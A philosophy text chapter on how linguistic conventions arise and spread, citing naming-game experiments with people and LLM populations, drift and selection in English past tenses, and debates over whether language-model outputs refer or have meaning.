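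Labels with parts do well under both demands. If every picture has its own unrelated label, a learner has to remember 27 labels. If every picture has the same label, she has to remember only one, but it can't tell her which picture is meant. If labels have parts, she has to remember only nine parts (for three colours, three shapes and three movements) and the order in which to combine them, and each of the 27 pictures still has its own label.

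The participants already spoke a language whose words and sentences have parts, so they may have imposed its structure on the alien language. Kirby and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment should then have had the same result. They are right, but the participants' own language may still have made labels with parts easier to notice and learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how such labels spread than of how the first human languages acquired grammar.

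The filter is also only a substitute for communication. The participants had nobody to talk to and couldn't have known that the researchers were removing ambiguous labels. In ordinary life, hearers do something similar. A speaker who uses the same word for the red circle and the blue one will sometimes get the wrong circle, which is a reason to use a different word.

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used simulated learners and experiments with people to study how learning and communication together shape language. They concluded that structure comes from a trade-off between learning, which favours languages that a short description can capture, and communication, which favours languages that distinguish between things. Learning alone leads towards a language with very few words. Communication alone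 doesn't require labels with parts, since two people who only ever talk to each other can memorise an arbitrary label for each thing. Labels with parts become useful when new people have to learn the language and then use it.

This partly addresses a limitation of the signaling game, in which each signal has to acquire its content separately. It also qualifies Millikan's account, which explains a form's survival mainly by its effects on hearers. Those effects explain why a language keeps a word for red, but learners' needs help explain why that word is a separate, reusable part.

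Repeated copying can produce some language-like features in material that has no meaning. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall meaningless sequences, and used each person's recalled sequences to train the next. The sequences developed statistical properties like those of language, which the researchers attribute to people remembering sequences in chunks. So language-like structure in a set of signs doesn't by itself show that the signs have content.

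### Newcomers and precedent

If people follow a convention because of precedent, groups with different histories should have different conventions, and newcomers should have to learn the local one. Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, found both in small groups that communicated by drawing. The researchers repeatedly replaced each group's most experienced member with someone new. The drawings quickly became simpler and more arbitrary, until experienced members of one group couldn't understand the drawings of another. Newcomers couldn't guess what the drawings meant either, but they learned and used them without being told to.

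Here the signs had hearers, or at least viewers, and their forms depended on earlier use in the same group, so they meet Millikan's conditions for conventions much more clearly than the labels in the first alien language do.

Newcomers don't always adopt an existing convention, though. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a colour-matching game on touch screens that other researchers had given to baboons. Pairs settled on an arbitrary ranking of the colours and used it to choose between any two. When an experienced player then joined a new partner, the new pair reached a convention faster, but its ranking didn't match the experienced player's old one. The experienced player had apparently brought the skill of coordinating by ranking colours without passing on the particular ranking. A newcomer to a pair is half of the population,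 whereas a newcomer to a larger group meets several people who already agree.

Mohan and Biro also found that pairs took longer to form a convention when they had more information, such as a view of each other's screens or an explanation of the task. This seems to count against the idea that conventions depend on what people know about each other, although Lewis's definition concerns what holds once a convention exists, not how quickly people reach it.

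### Agreeing on a name

The drawing groups were small, and their members met repeatedly. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a larger population could agree on a name when each person was only trying to match one partner at a time. They recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, two players each typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both earned 50 cents. If they didn't, both lost 25 cents, unless they had no earnings to lose. The players then saw each other's choices and moved on to other partners. They didn't know the group's size and earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

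The result depended on who played with whom. In some groups of 24, each person could play with only four others, who were either nearby in the network or linked to them at random. These groups started well, and in some of the groups with nearby partners half of all attempts matched as early as the fourth round. But neighbours settled on local names that competed with those of other neighbourhoods, and the success rate never rose above 75 per cent in 25 rounds. By the end, the most popular name had reached on average only a third of the population.

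In other groups, any player could meet any other. These players did worse at first because they rarely met the same partner again, but their early failures prevented local names from taking hold. One name spread to more than 60 per cent of the players by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also agreed on a name in about the same number of rounds.

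An already popular name, such as a common first name, might have had an advantage from the start. Centola and Baronchelli checked this by giving some groups a fixed list of ten names, in a different random order for each player, and got the same results. In the other groups, players proposed more names than there were players.

A survey after the game asked players for the most popular name and the size of the group. Everyone who answered in the fully mixed groups knew the name, but nobody knew how many people were using it. So the players can't have begun with common knowledge of what the whole group would do. A defender of Lewis could say that by the end they all expected any new partner to use the name, and could have worked out that their partners expected the same. The experiment is still good evidence that people can reach a convention without first having the common knowledge Lewis's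 definition requires.

The name in this game is conventional, since any other would have worked equally well, but it hardly works as a sign. The face never changed, so no rule paired different names with different faces, and players didn't use the name to tell each other anything. They only had to match, like the two drivers on the narrow road. The game tests how a population settles on one of many equal options. To explain how the chosen option comes to mean anything, we need something like the lantern game.

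A determined minority can change the name a group has agreed on. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed confederates in groups that mixed freely, and varied the confederates' share of the group. The confederates stuck to a different name whatever anyone else did. The experiments support a threshold of about 25 per cent, above which the rest of the group adopts the minority's name. The new name doesn't have to be better, as long as it comes up often enough in people's recent encounters.

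### Chance and selection in the history of English

Nobody can rerun the history of English from different starting points, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell why one form replaced another. Speakers may have preferred "spilled" to "spilt", or "spilled" may have spread by luck. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues tested these explanations with methods from population genetics in *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016; later version in *Nature*, 2017).

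Their model of luck, called drift, assumes that speakers have no preference and simply copy what they happen to hear. Let p be the share of past-tense uses of "spill" that have the form "spilled". Suppose that each generation produces N uses, and that each one copies a randomly chosen earlier use. The expected share in the next generation is still p, but the actual share typically differs from it by about

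√[p(1 − p)/N]

If p is 0.5, this is 5 percentage points when N is 100 and half a point when N is 10,000. Small random changes add up over many generations, so one form can eventually replace the other even if neither is better. In the statistical analysis, N is an estimate of how weak the effect of chance is, not a count of speakers or words. It should be lower for rare words than for common ones.

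Selection adds a constant bias towards one variant. If speakers favour "spilled" with strength s, its share p tends to grow by about sp(1 − p) each generation. This equation has the same form as the one for the spread of a lantern code. Growth is slow when "spilled" is rare, fastest when its share is about half, and slow again when it is nearly universal, so its graph is S-shaped. Linguists have often taken S-shaped curves as a sign of selection. Ahern and colleagues showed that drift can produce them too, especially when researchers group texts into periods and average out the fluctuations.

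They therefore tested whether the changes from one period to the next were too consistent in direction for drift to explain, whatever the value of N. They examined 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, using about 700,000 examples from American texts from 1810 to 2009. Drift was an unlikely explanation for only six verbs, at the usual threshold of 5 per cent. In four of these, the irregular form was gaining: "dove" on "dived", "woke" on "waked", "lit" on "lighted" and "snuck" on "sneaked". In the other two, the regular form was gaining: "weaved" on "wove" and "smelled" on "smelt".

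Even if drift explained everything, 36 tests at this threshold would produce about two false positives on average, so some of the six may be mistakes. Together, the results were still very unlikely under drift alone. The test couldn't rule out chance for well-known cases of regularization such as "spilled" and "burned", but it may have missed a weak preference. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) discusses the difficulties of this kind of inference.

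The results for grammar were also mixed. Early modern speakers began to say "You did not ask" instead of "You asked not", and "Did you ask a question?" instead of "Asked you a question?" The researchers found evidence of selection for "do" in negative statements and commands but not in questions, where it began. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences because this was more consistent or easier to process. They also found selection at both steps in the history of negation, from "Ic ne secge" to "I ne seye not" and then to "I say not".

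In drift, each use copies earlier uses in proportion to how common they were, so the outcome in effect depends on weight of precedent alone. If "spilled" replaced "spilt" by drift, the change is no reason to think that "spilled" has a function that "spilt" lacked. Speakers use both forms to show that the spilling is in the past, and that shared function explains why people kept using some past tense of "spill".

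Evidence of selection doesn't show that two forms differ in function either. The test detects any consistent advantage, and "snuck" may have gained on "sneaked" for reasons unrelated to what hearers learn from it. The same is probably true of how "helped" gained on "holp".

### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with language models in place of people. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent's prompt included a record of its own last five rounds. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a two-player game and included an instruction to maximise Player 1's points. It didn't mention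 a population or that partners would change.

The researchers tested three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, all since replaced by newer models. Every population agreed on one letter, and all but those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds per agent. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

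The models' weights never changed during the game, so the convention existed only in the agents' records. To see how an agent used its record, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 a choice between the letters Q and M many times over. The table gives its choices, in per cent, with no record and after one round:

| Agent's record | Chooses Q | Chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Both players chose Q | 99.7 | 0.3 |
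| Both players chose M | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| Agent chose Q, partner chose M | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| Agent chose M, partner chose Q | 99.5 | 0.5 |

These figures are close to a direct test of Millikan's definition of copying. After a round in which its partner chose M, the agent nearly always chose M, and if the partner had chosen Q, it would nearly always have chosen Q. The agent's letter has its form because of its partner's previous letter, so agents reproduce letters from each other. At this stage they follow precedent with almost no preference for either letter.

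A preference for M appeared one round later. An agent that had failed twice, first by choosing M when its partner chose Q and then by choosing Q when its partner chose M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q next only 45.1 per cent of the time, though the two figures would have been equal if it had no preference. Across the eight most likely two-round histories, the average chance of choosing M was about 56 per cent. As M became more common, agents met it more often in successful rounds, and populations ended up agreeing on M much more often than on Q.

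Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because an agent with an empty record shows no significant preference. The term could mislead, because the tendency is present in the single model from the beginning and only affects choices once there is a record to respond to. Since every agent runs on the same model, all 24 share the tendency, and it has far more influence than one person's quirk would have in a human group. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 before developers had trained it to follow instructions, and it developed a strong bias even sooner, so instruction training isn't the cause.

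The bias also affected how well a convention lasted. The researchers started some populations with every record showing agreement on one letter, then added "committed" agents that always chose the other. With Llama 3, agreement on the weaker letter was overturned when about 2 per cent of the population was committed, which is one agent in 48. In one case with Llama 2, it took 67 per cent. The threshold in human groups, about 25 per cent, falls between these. Llama 3.1 populations moved from the weaker letter to the stronger one without any committed agents.

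Despite that last result, the stronger letter is a convention by Millikan's test, because the other letter would have earned the same points if every agent had used it. But precedent explains less of its success than it does in the human game. If all the agents' records disappeared, a Llama 3.1 population would probably return to the same letter, just as people who had forgotten the word "cuckoo" might invent it again. The weaker letter depends entirely on precedent, which wasn't enough to keep it in use.

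### Whether the models recalled the game

These models' training data probably included text about coordination games, particularly the naming game. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the populations may have reproduced what researchers had already written about such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the players would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg argue that we can't tell from the agents' choices whether a convention has formed or the models are reproducing their training data.

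They also object that after a match, the simulation's code reduces an agent's list of words to the successful one, so it is trivial that the agent repeats that word. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is standard in the naming game, and that the interesting question is how a whole population agrees when different pairs first succeed with different words. The choices between Q and M are a better answer to the objection, because the model repeated a successful letter even though the other was still available.

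The original experiment already included some precautions against the main objection. The researchers reworded the prompt and replaced the letters with random six-character strings that no one is likely to have written about, and populations still agreed. Barrie and Törnberg reply that a model can recognise the structure of the game whatever the symbols are. This seems right, because a model that can't recall a particular answer for new symbols can still recall a strategy.

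The reply's stronger argument is that the recalled strategy wouldn't produce the result. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, every response was one opponent. Against one opponent, it makes sense to keep using the first letter that works. But if all 24 agents did this, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the population would never agree.

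We can use the figures for Llama 3.1 to check a slightly better strategy, in which agents remember only one round, always repeat a letter after a success and always switch to their partner's letter after a failure. When an agent using Q met one using M, both would switch, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore has to come from occasional exceptions to this rule and from how agents respond to records of more than one round, and the models' answers about optimal play mention neither.

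Flint Ashery and colleagues also make a less convincing argument from the committed minorities. They argue that a model following a script would stay with the established letter, because that is the standard advice for a coordination game, but the populations switched. However, a model could have learned from human writing to match its partners' recent choices, and that habit would also let a minority win. The minorities' success shows that the agents responded to what happened in the game, but not that the way they responded was independent of training.

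Whether the agents' agreement is a convention depends on whether they recall an outcome from training or a way of playing. If training had fixed which letter would win, their agreement would be no more conventional than that of two people who both know the capital of France. The evidence is against this, because agents copied whichever letter they met and populations of the same model didn't always choose the same one. If training supplied only a general readiness to match others, the agents are much like the people in Centola and Baronchelli's game, who had also learned to coordinate long before they played it. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do, and we would still say that the students coordinate.

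Like the name for the face, the letters in these populations lack content because no mapping rule pairs different letters with different states of the world. The populations also had no newcomers who had to learn an established letter from agents that would later leave. The experiment is evidence that language models can copy forms from each other and settle on one, which is the part of Millikan's account that doesn't depend on meaning.

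## Training on text as a way of copying words

The agents in the naming game copied letters from the records in their prompts, but most of a model's words come from its training. To find out whether a model's "hot" belongs to the same lineage as ours, we can follow the word from a human writer to the training text, from the text to the network's weights, and from the weights to a new token, applying Millikan's definition of reproduction at each step.

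### From a writer's "hot" to a model's

Someone writes "Careful, the pan is hot" on a cooking website. Her "hot" reproduces uses she has heard and read. A program then copies the page into a collection of training text, much as a photocopier would. The stored word has its letters because the word on the page had them, so a misprint on the page would appear in the collection too.

Next, software replaces each text unit with a number. The number doesn't resemble the unit, but copying can go through an intermediate step that doesn't resemble the original. Jan, for example, copied the thread of Jon's bolt by way of a nut, which had the opposite shape. The software keeps a list of which number stands for which unit, so it can turn the numbers back into letters at the end.

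During text training, the network gives each possible next unit a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum covers all the units. If the training procedure could change the scores directly, a step of size η would raise the score of the unit that actually comes next by η(1 − p) and lower the score of every other unit by ηp, where p is that unit's own probability. Suppose the network has just read "Careful, the pan is", and that only three words could follow. The table gives their probabilities before and after one step, with η = 1, which is far larger than in practice:

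| | "hot" | "cold" | "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After a step, if the text has "hot" | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| After a step, if the text has "cold" | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Real training changes the weights, so each step also affects what the network predicts for similar passages. But the writer's "hot" still makes the network slightly more likely to produce "hot" in such places, and if she had written "cold", the network would have become slightly more likely to produce "cold". Millikan's third condition requires this dependence.

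When a user asks about frying, the network gives "hot" a high probability, and the software picks and prints it. The new token has that form because earlier tokens in the training text had it.

No single earlier use of a common word matters much. If the cookery page had never existed, the model would almost certainly still write "hot" in the same places. The same is true of a child who has heard "dog" from several people, because her word, like the model's, depends on all the earlier uses taken together. The model's use of a rare name that appears on only a few pages depends much more on each page.

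The software also picks at random among the probable units. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, contrast this with a person's choice of words. Someone giving directions may choose between several phrasings, but they all describe the same route, whereas the software may pick a unit that leads to a different answer. This helps to explain why a model can contradict itself from one conversation to the next. The words are still copies, because chance affects which word comes out, not how people have spelled and used it.

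Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that software cuts text into units by how often strings of letters occur, without regard to meaning. A model may therefore have to build "Peano" from meaningless pieces. But a person who types "Peano" also builds it from meaningless letters, and she has still copied the name if she has copied their order. New names that a model makes up are a harder case, since they have no earlier uses to copy.

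A model trained only on text copies less than a child does. The one-year-old who said "gog" had copied a link between the sound and the family's dog, while the model has copied links between "dog" and other words, such as "barked" and "lead". Many current models also learn from images, but the philosophical dispute is mostly about text. If a text-trained model's "dog" is about dogs, the word must have kept this content from its earlier uses, because the model had no other contact with dogs.

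### Swapping "hot" and "cold"

Suppose English speakers had always used "hot" and "cold" the other way round. A cookery page would say "Careful, the pan is cold", and other pages would say that ice is hot. The training procedure handles the two words only as numbers, so it would produce much the same network as it does now, with the words' roles exchanged. The model would write "cold dog" and "Hot War" where it now writes "hot dog" and "Cold War". Asked about the surface of the sun, it would answer that it was extremely cold, which would be true in that version of English.

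A chance resemblance fails this test. If ants happened to trace "hot" in the sand, their trail would have been the same no matter what English speakers had done with the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a counterfactual with the opposite result. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had written exactly the same texts as English speakers, training would have produced the same weights and outputs. They use this case to argue against the claim that a model's outputs depend on whether its training text is intelligible.

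Swapping "hot" and "cold" changes the training text, whereas English* changes only what the text means. Reproduction requires that the copy depend on the original text, not on what that text means. A photocopier gets the same results as the model on both tests. Its copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* would have been different if Carson had used different words, but the same if she had been writing the same words in English*. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful.

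People can fail the English* test too. Mandelkern and Linzen retell Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said the same things about "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each word's history involved a different liquid. So a model's "water" could refer to H₂O even if nothing inside the model distinguishes H₂O from XYZ.

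### The causal-chain argument

Twin Earth is one of the standard cases for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Externalists rejected the older view that a name refers to whoever fits the information the speaker associates with it. Luke's only information about Peano is a sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. Luke's message is about Peano and is false, but the older view implies that it is about Gödel, who did prove this, and is therefore true.

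Luke may also believe that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", but his use of the name doesn't depend on that belief to pick out the right man. He would still be writing about Peano if, as Mandelkern and Linzen suppose, following Kripke, both men had gone by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and people had started calling them "Peano" and "Gödel" only later.

Kripke proposed instead that a name refers through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads "from link to link" to people who know almost nothing about its bearer. Luke is at the end of such a chain. Common nouns can work similarly. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but if someone like him points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he has said something false. His word refers to beeches because of how other people, including experts on trees,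 have used it.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models in three steps:

1. A speaker can refer to something without having experienced it, having true beliefs about it or being able to identify it. A suitable history is enough.
2. A model's training text consists of words that already have such histories. People wrote "Peano" in it because of a chain that goes back to Peano.
3. If the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" in this way, its "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, whatever the model knows or lacks.

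The argument is a reply to an objection by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns to imitate English by eavesdropping on people on land, and argued that it couldn't learn the meaning of "coconut" because it couldn't connect the word with anything in its experience. Putnam couldn't have picked out a beech, but his word "beech" still referred to beeches. In the same way, the octopus's word might refer to coconuts even if Bender and Koller are right about what the octopus knows.

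The third step is much less certain. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models at least look like members of our linguistic community, since they use words in ordinary ways when they talk with us, but they don't claim to have proved it. They support this with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply. In time he learns to write "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most of us would accept that he has joined our community and is referring to Peano.

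Izzy's case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about models, because he has a human mind and presumably wants to get out. A sceptic can say that Izzy's words refer because he means something by them.

### Which words the argument covers

A causal chain needs a bearer and a first use. "Peano" has both, but many words have neither. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions but object to extending it to language in general. For example, it is hard to imagine someone pointing at something and naming it "because", or to say what "every" refers to.

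Millikan's lineages don't have this limit, since they don't have to begin with a naming. People have copied "because" from each other for centuries, in the same way that they copy "Peano". The swapping test also works for such words. If English speakers had always used "and" to mean "or" and "or" to mean "and", a model would too. But a lineage gives "because" its content only if the word has a function to pass on, whereas a causal chain gives "Peano" its content by leading back to a particular man.

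Some philosophers say that "and" gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, such as from "A and B" to A. A model that followed the same pattern would then mean the same by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have this pattern too. A lamp that lights only when both switches are on behaves like "and", but it doesn't mean anything. This is a good reason not to rely on the pattern alone, but the model's "and", unlike the lamp, is also a copy of the English word.

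In 2018, Borg doubted that Millikan's functions could give words a definite content. In *LLMs, Turing Tests and Chinese Rooms* (2025), she argues instead that a model's individual words get their content through deference to the community. Putnam deferred in this sense when he used "beech" for whatever trees experts call beeches.

A language model may not defer to anyone. It depends on the community more than Putnam did in one way, because text training treats what people wrote as the only standard of correctness. But it also depends on the community less, since Putnam would have accepted a botanist's correction, while the basic training procedure gives a botanist's use of "beech" no more authority than anyone else's. A user can correct a trained model during a conversation, but the correction doesn't change its weights. The model therefore depends on how people use words without necessarily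 recognising anyone as an authority. If deference requires such recognition, then deferring comes close to having the intention that Kripke thought speakers needed.

### Kripke's condition

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke added a condition to his account of chains. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing the previous speaker did. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet this condition. His "Napoleon" comes from the emperor's name, so without the condition, his account would imply that he refers to the emperor whenever he uses the name for his pet.

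Ostertag, in *Large Language Models and Externalism about Reference* (2024), denies that models have the intention that reference requires. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on how much the intention involves. By elimination, they arrive at an implicit intention to use the name as one's community does. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel. Nor can it involve explicit thoughts about reference and linguistic communities, because small children use names successfully without them. Luke has the implicit intention and the ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. One could still argue that any intention requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds or goals of one's own, and that models lack these.

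We can also explain what is different about the aardvark case without mentioning intentions. Suppose "Napoleon" had always been the name of a composer. Kripke could still have chosen it for his aardvark and said exactly the same things about the animal, because he copied only the sound of the name and not the way people used it. But a model trained on text about the composer would have produced "Napoleon" in sentences about symphonies. The model's use of the name, like Luke's, depends on how other people use it, while Kripke's use of it for his aardvark doesn't.

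If Kripke's condition is meant only to exclude people who take a name and do something new with it, this difference may be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions do more than this.

### The case that outputs are meaningless

One argument is that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions, so their outputs have no meaning.

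To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window. She believes it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word was about, even though all the other evidence pointed to a cricket bat.

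They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. For example, if Sita says there is something in the boot, she may be using British English to talk about a car or Canadian English to talk about footwear. She doesn't have to think about conventions to do this. On their account, she has the required intention if a thought containing the concept of a car boot leads her to say "boot".

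Their second premise is that nothing in a model plays the role of such concepts. If someone asked Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she would answer by remembering facts about trains. A model, they argue, has stored only facts about which units follow which. The same kind of network could process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and it has no information that its numbers stand for words. They add that "bat" has the same number whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so a model can't distinguish the two.

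This last claim is true only at the start of the process. Once a transformer has taken the rest of the passage into account, it has a different list of numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that two lists can differ without representing two kinds of thing in the world. That is a fair answer, but it shifts the disagreement from the ambiguity of "bat" to whether anything in a model represents bats.

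The first premise also seems too strong. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that meaning is "a low bar" that a system can clear without having a mind. They point out that even people don't always say what they have in mind. Someone who means to say "Turn left" but says "Turn right" has given the wrong directions, and her intention doesn't make "right" mean left. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers can't choose meanings as Humpty Dumpty does. The case of the bat supports the weaker conclusion that an intention can select between two contents a word already has.

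Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an explanation of why a model's outputs seem meaningful. If Sita found an ant's trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read it as English, although she would admit that the ant hadn't said anything. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call what she finds in the trail "ersatz meaning", and think we read models' outputs the same way because doing so is often useful.

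The usefulness of a language model's answers needs explaining. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a children's camp that was open on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. If ants had traced the name of a camp in the sand, he would have been very lucky to find a camp of that name with a free place. He could use the names in GPT-5's answer to find real camps at least partly because people had used those names for those camps.

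Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still deny that the answer had meaning in Grice's nonnatural sense, since measles spots are also useful to a doctor without having such meaning. But spots can't be wrong about measles, whereas we would say the answer was wrong if one of the camps hadn't existed. On the ersatz view, it would have been wrong only within the pretence. That is possible, but it seems unnecessary if the words already have content from their history.

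### Replies that replace the intention

*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) gives the most direct reply to the objection about intentions. Koch accepts for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and asks when a human speaker needs the intention that Kripke described. She can't need it every time she uses a name, since people mostly use names automatically. Once she has learned "Obama", it is enough that she doesn't decide to use it for someone else. But when she first learns the name, something has to connect her future use with other people's past use. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that the design of the training does it in a model, by making the model continue using words as the people who wrote its training text used them.

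In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green rejects Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as people. Models learn from the statistics of large collections of text, and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he never claimed that people and models work alike, and that on a causal theory speakers don't have to be able to recognise what they refer to. Koch seems right, since a blind person can refer to the same beach ball, and calculators add correctly without doing it as we do.

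Koch also says that a model isn't a free agent and can't decide to give a name a new use. But a user can introduce a new use, for example by writing that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asking what Napoleon should eat. The model will then answer about the aardvark. This is still borrowing, because the model has taken the new use from her, and Koch allows that a name from a chat can keep its reference within that chat. He also admits that developers could train a system to depart from human usage. His argument therefore depends on the goal of the training, and it fits text training best, because the goal there is to match what people wrote.

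Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, goes further than Koch by dropping the demand for a substitute. On her view, mechanical repetition can be enough for reference. In the abstract of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp says that words get some of their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person using them, and some from the language itself, whatever that person believes or intends. Human speech has both kinds of meaning, while a model's output has only the second. This matches the distinction between speaker's meaning and conventional content, and it allows model outputs to differ from human speech without being meaningless.

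Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a machine without intentions can pass on meaning, but only if its input is meaningful and the process preserves that meaning. A photograph of the ant's trail has no more meaning than the trail, and someone who copied *Silent Spring* by hand too carelessly would lose Carson's meaning. They doubt that a model preserves the meaning of its training text, because they take the English* case to show that the model's outputs depend on the text's statistics and not on whether anyone can understand the text.

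Their doubt is stronger for sentences than for words. Suppose someone cuts words out of a newspaper and the wind rearranges them to read "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Nobody has made a claim about Peano, but the scrap with "Peano" on it is still a printed copy of his name. Unlike the wind, a language model also copies how people combine words. If it produces the same sentence, "Peano" is the subject of "proved" because people write about mathematicians that way. But when the sentence is new, the model isn't copying any particular person's claim.

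Green's own proposal covers whole sentences and all kinds of words. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as parts of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. He would have said something true if the dog was barking. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because the sentence's grammar would not have influenced where the dust fell. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

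Koch has two objections. First, Austin required people to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which seems to involve an intention. Someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't performed a phatic act, however good her grammar is. Second, Koch imagines making up a name, "Buguhajorishka", that happens to belong to a real person he has never heard of. He would be using the name grammatically, but he clearly wouldn't be referring to that person.

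The second objection shows that grammar can't connect a name with its bearer. Green could say that the words must also come from the language, as the Swahili words did and the invented name didn't. That requirement would also exclude the cough, which isn't a copy of "go". But the words' history would then explain most of the connection, and the appeal to phatic acts would add little to the claim that the model has copied its words. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects such histories for models altogether and traces the meaning of their outputs to their designers' intentions.

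### Ambiguous names

Many people and things share names with others, which is a problem for every view that explains reference without appealing to intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "Muhammad", which is the name of millions of men. A model may have only one entry for the name, and its training text may mention the boxer Muhammad Ali more than any other Muhammad. If the name refers to whoever is mainly responsible for that entry, a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer.

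The copying view doesn't have this absurd implication, because who the name refers to depends on where this particular token came from. The chatbot took the name from the customer's record, where people had put it to refer to him. If the customer's name had been Fatima, the chatbot would have written "Fatima", and the boxer's fame made no difference to the output.

The same test works for names that a model takes from its training. Green discusses "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Suppose a model writes that Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause. The model would have written "Theron" if people had always called the philosopher that, but it would still have written "Aristotle" if the magnate had had a different name. This token of the name therefore belongs to the philosopher's lineage. If the model writes about Aristotle's marriage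 to Jackie Kennedy, the same test places the name in the magnate's lineage.

This also explains why "bat" means the animal when a chatbot, asked about flying mammals, replies that a bat is a mammal that can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about which kind of bat the word means, and that we choose the animal because it makes the sentence informative. But if zoologists and everyone else had called the animals "flitters", the chatbot would have written "flitter", whereas renaming the cricket bat would have had no effect.

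Sita was thinking of an animal, so she used the word that English speakers use for that animal. If they had called it a flitter, she would have said "flitter". A person's intention determines which lineage she copies from, and the rest of the text can do the same for a model.

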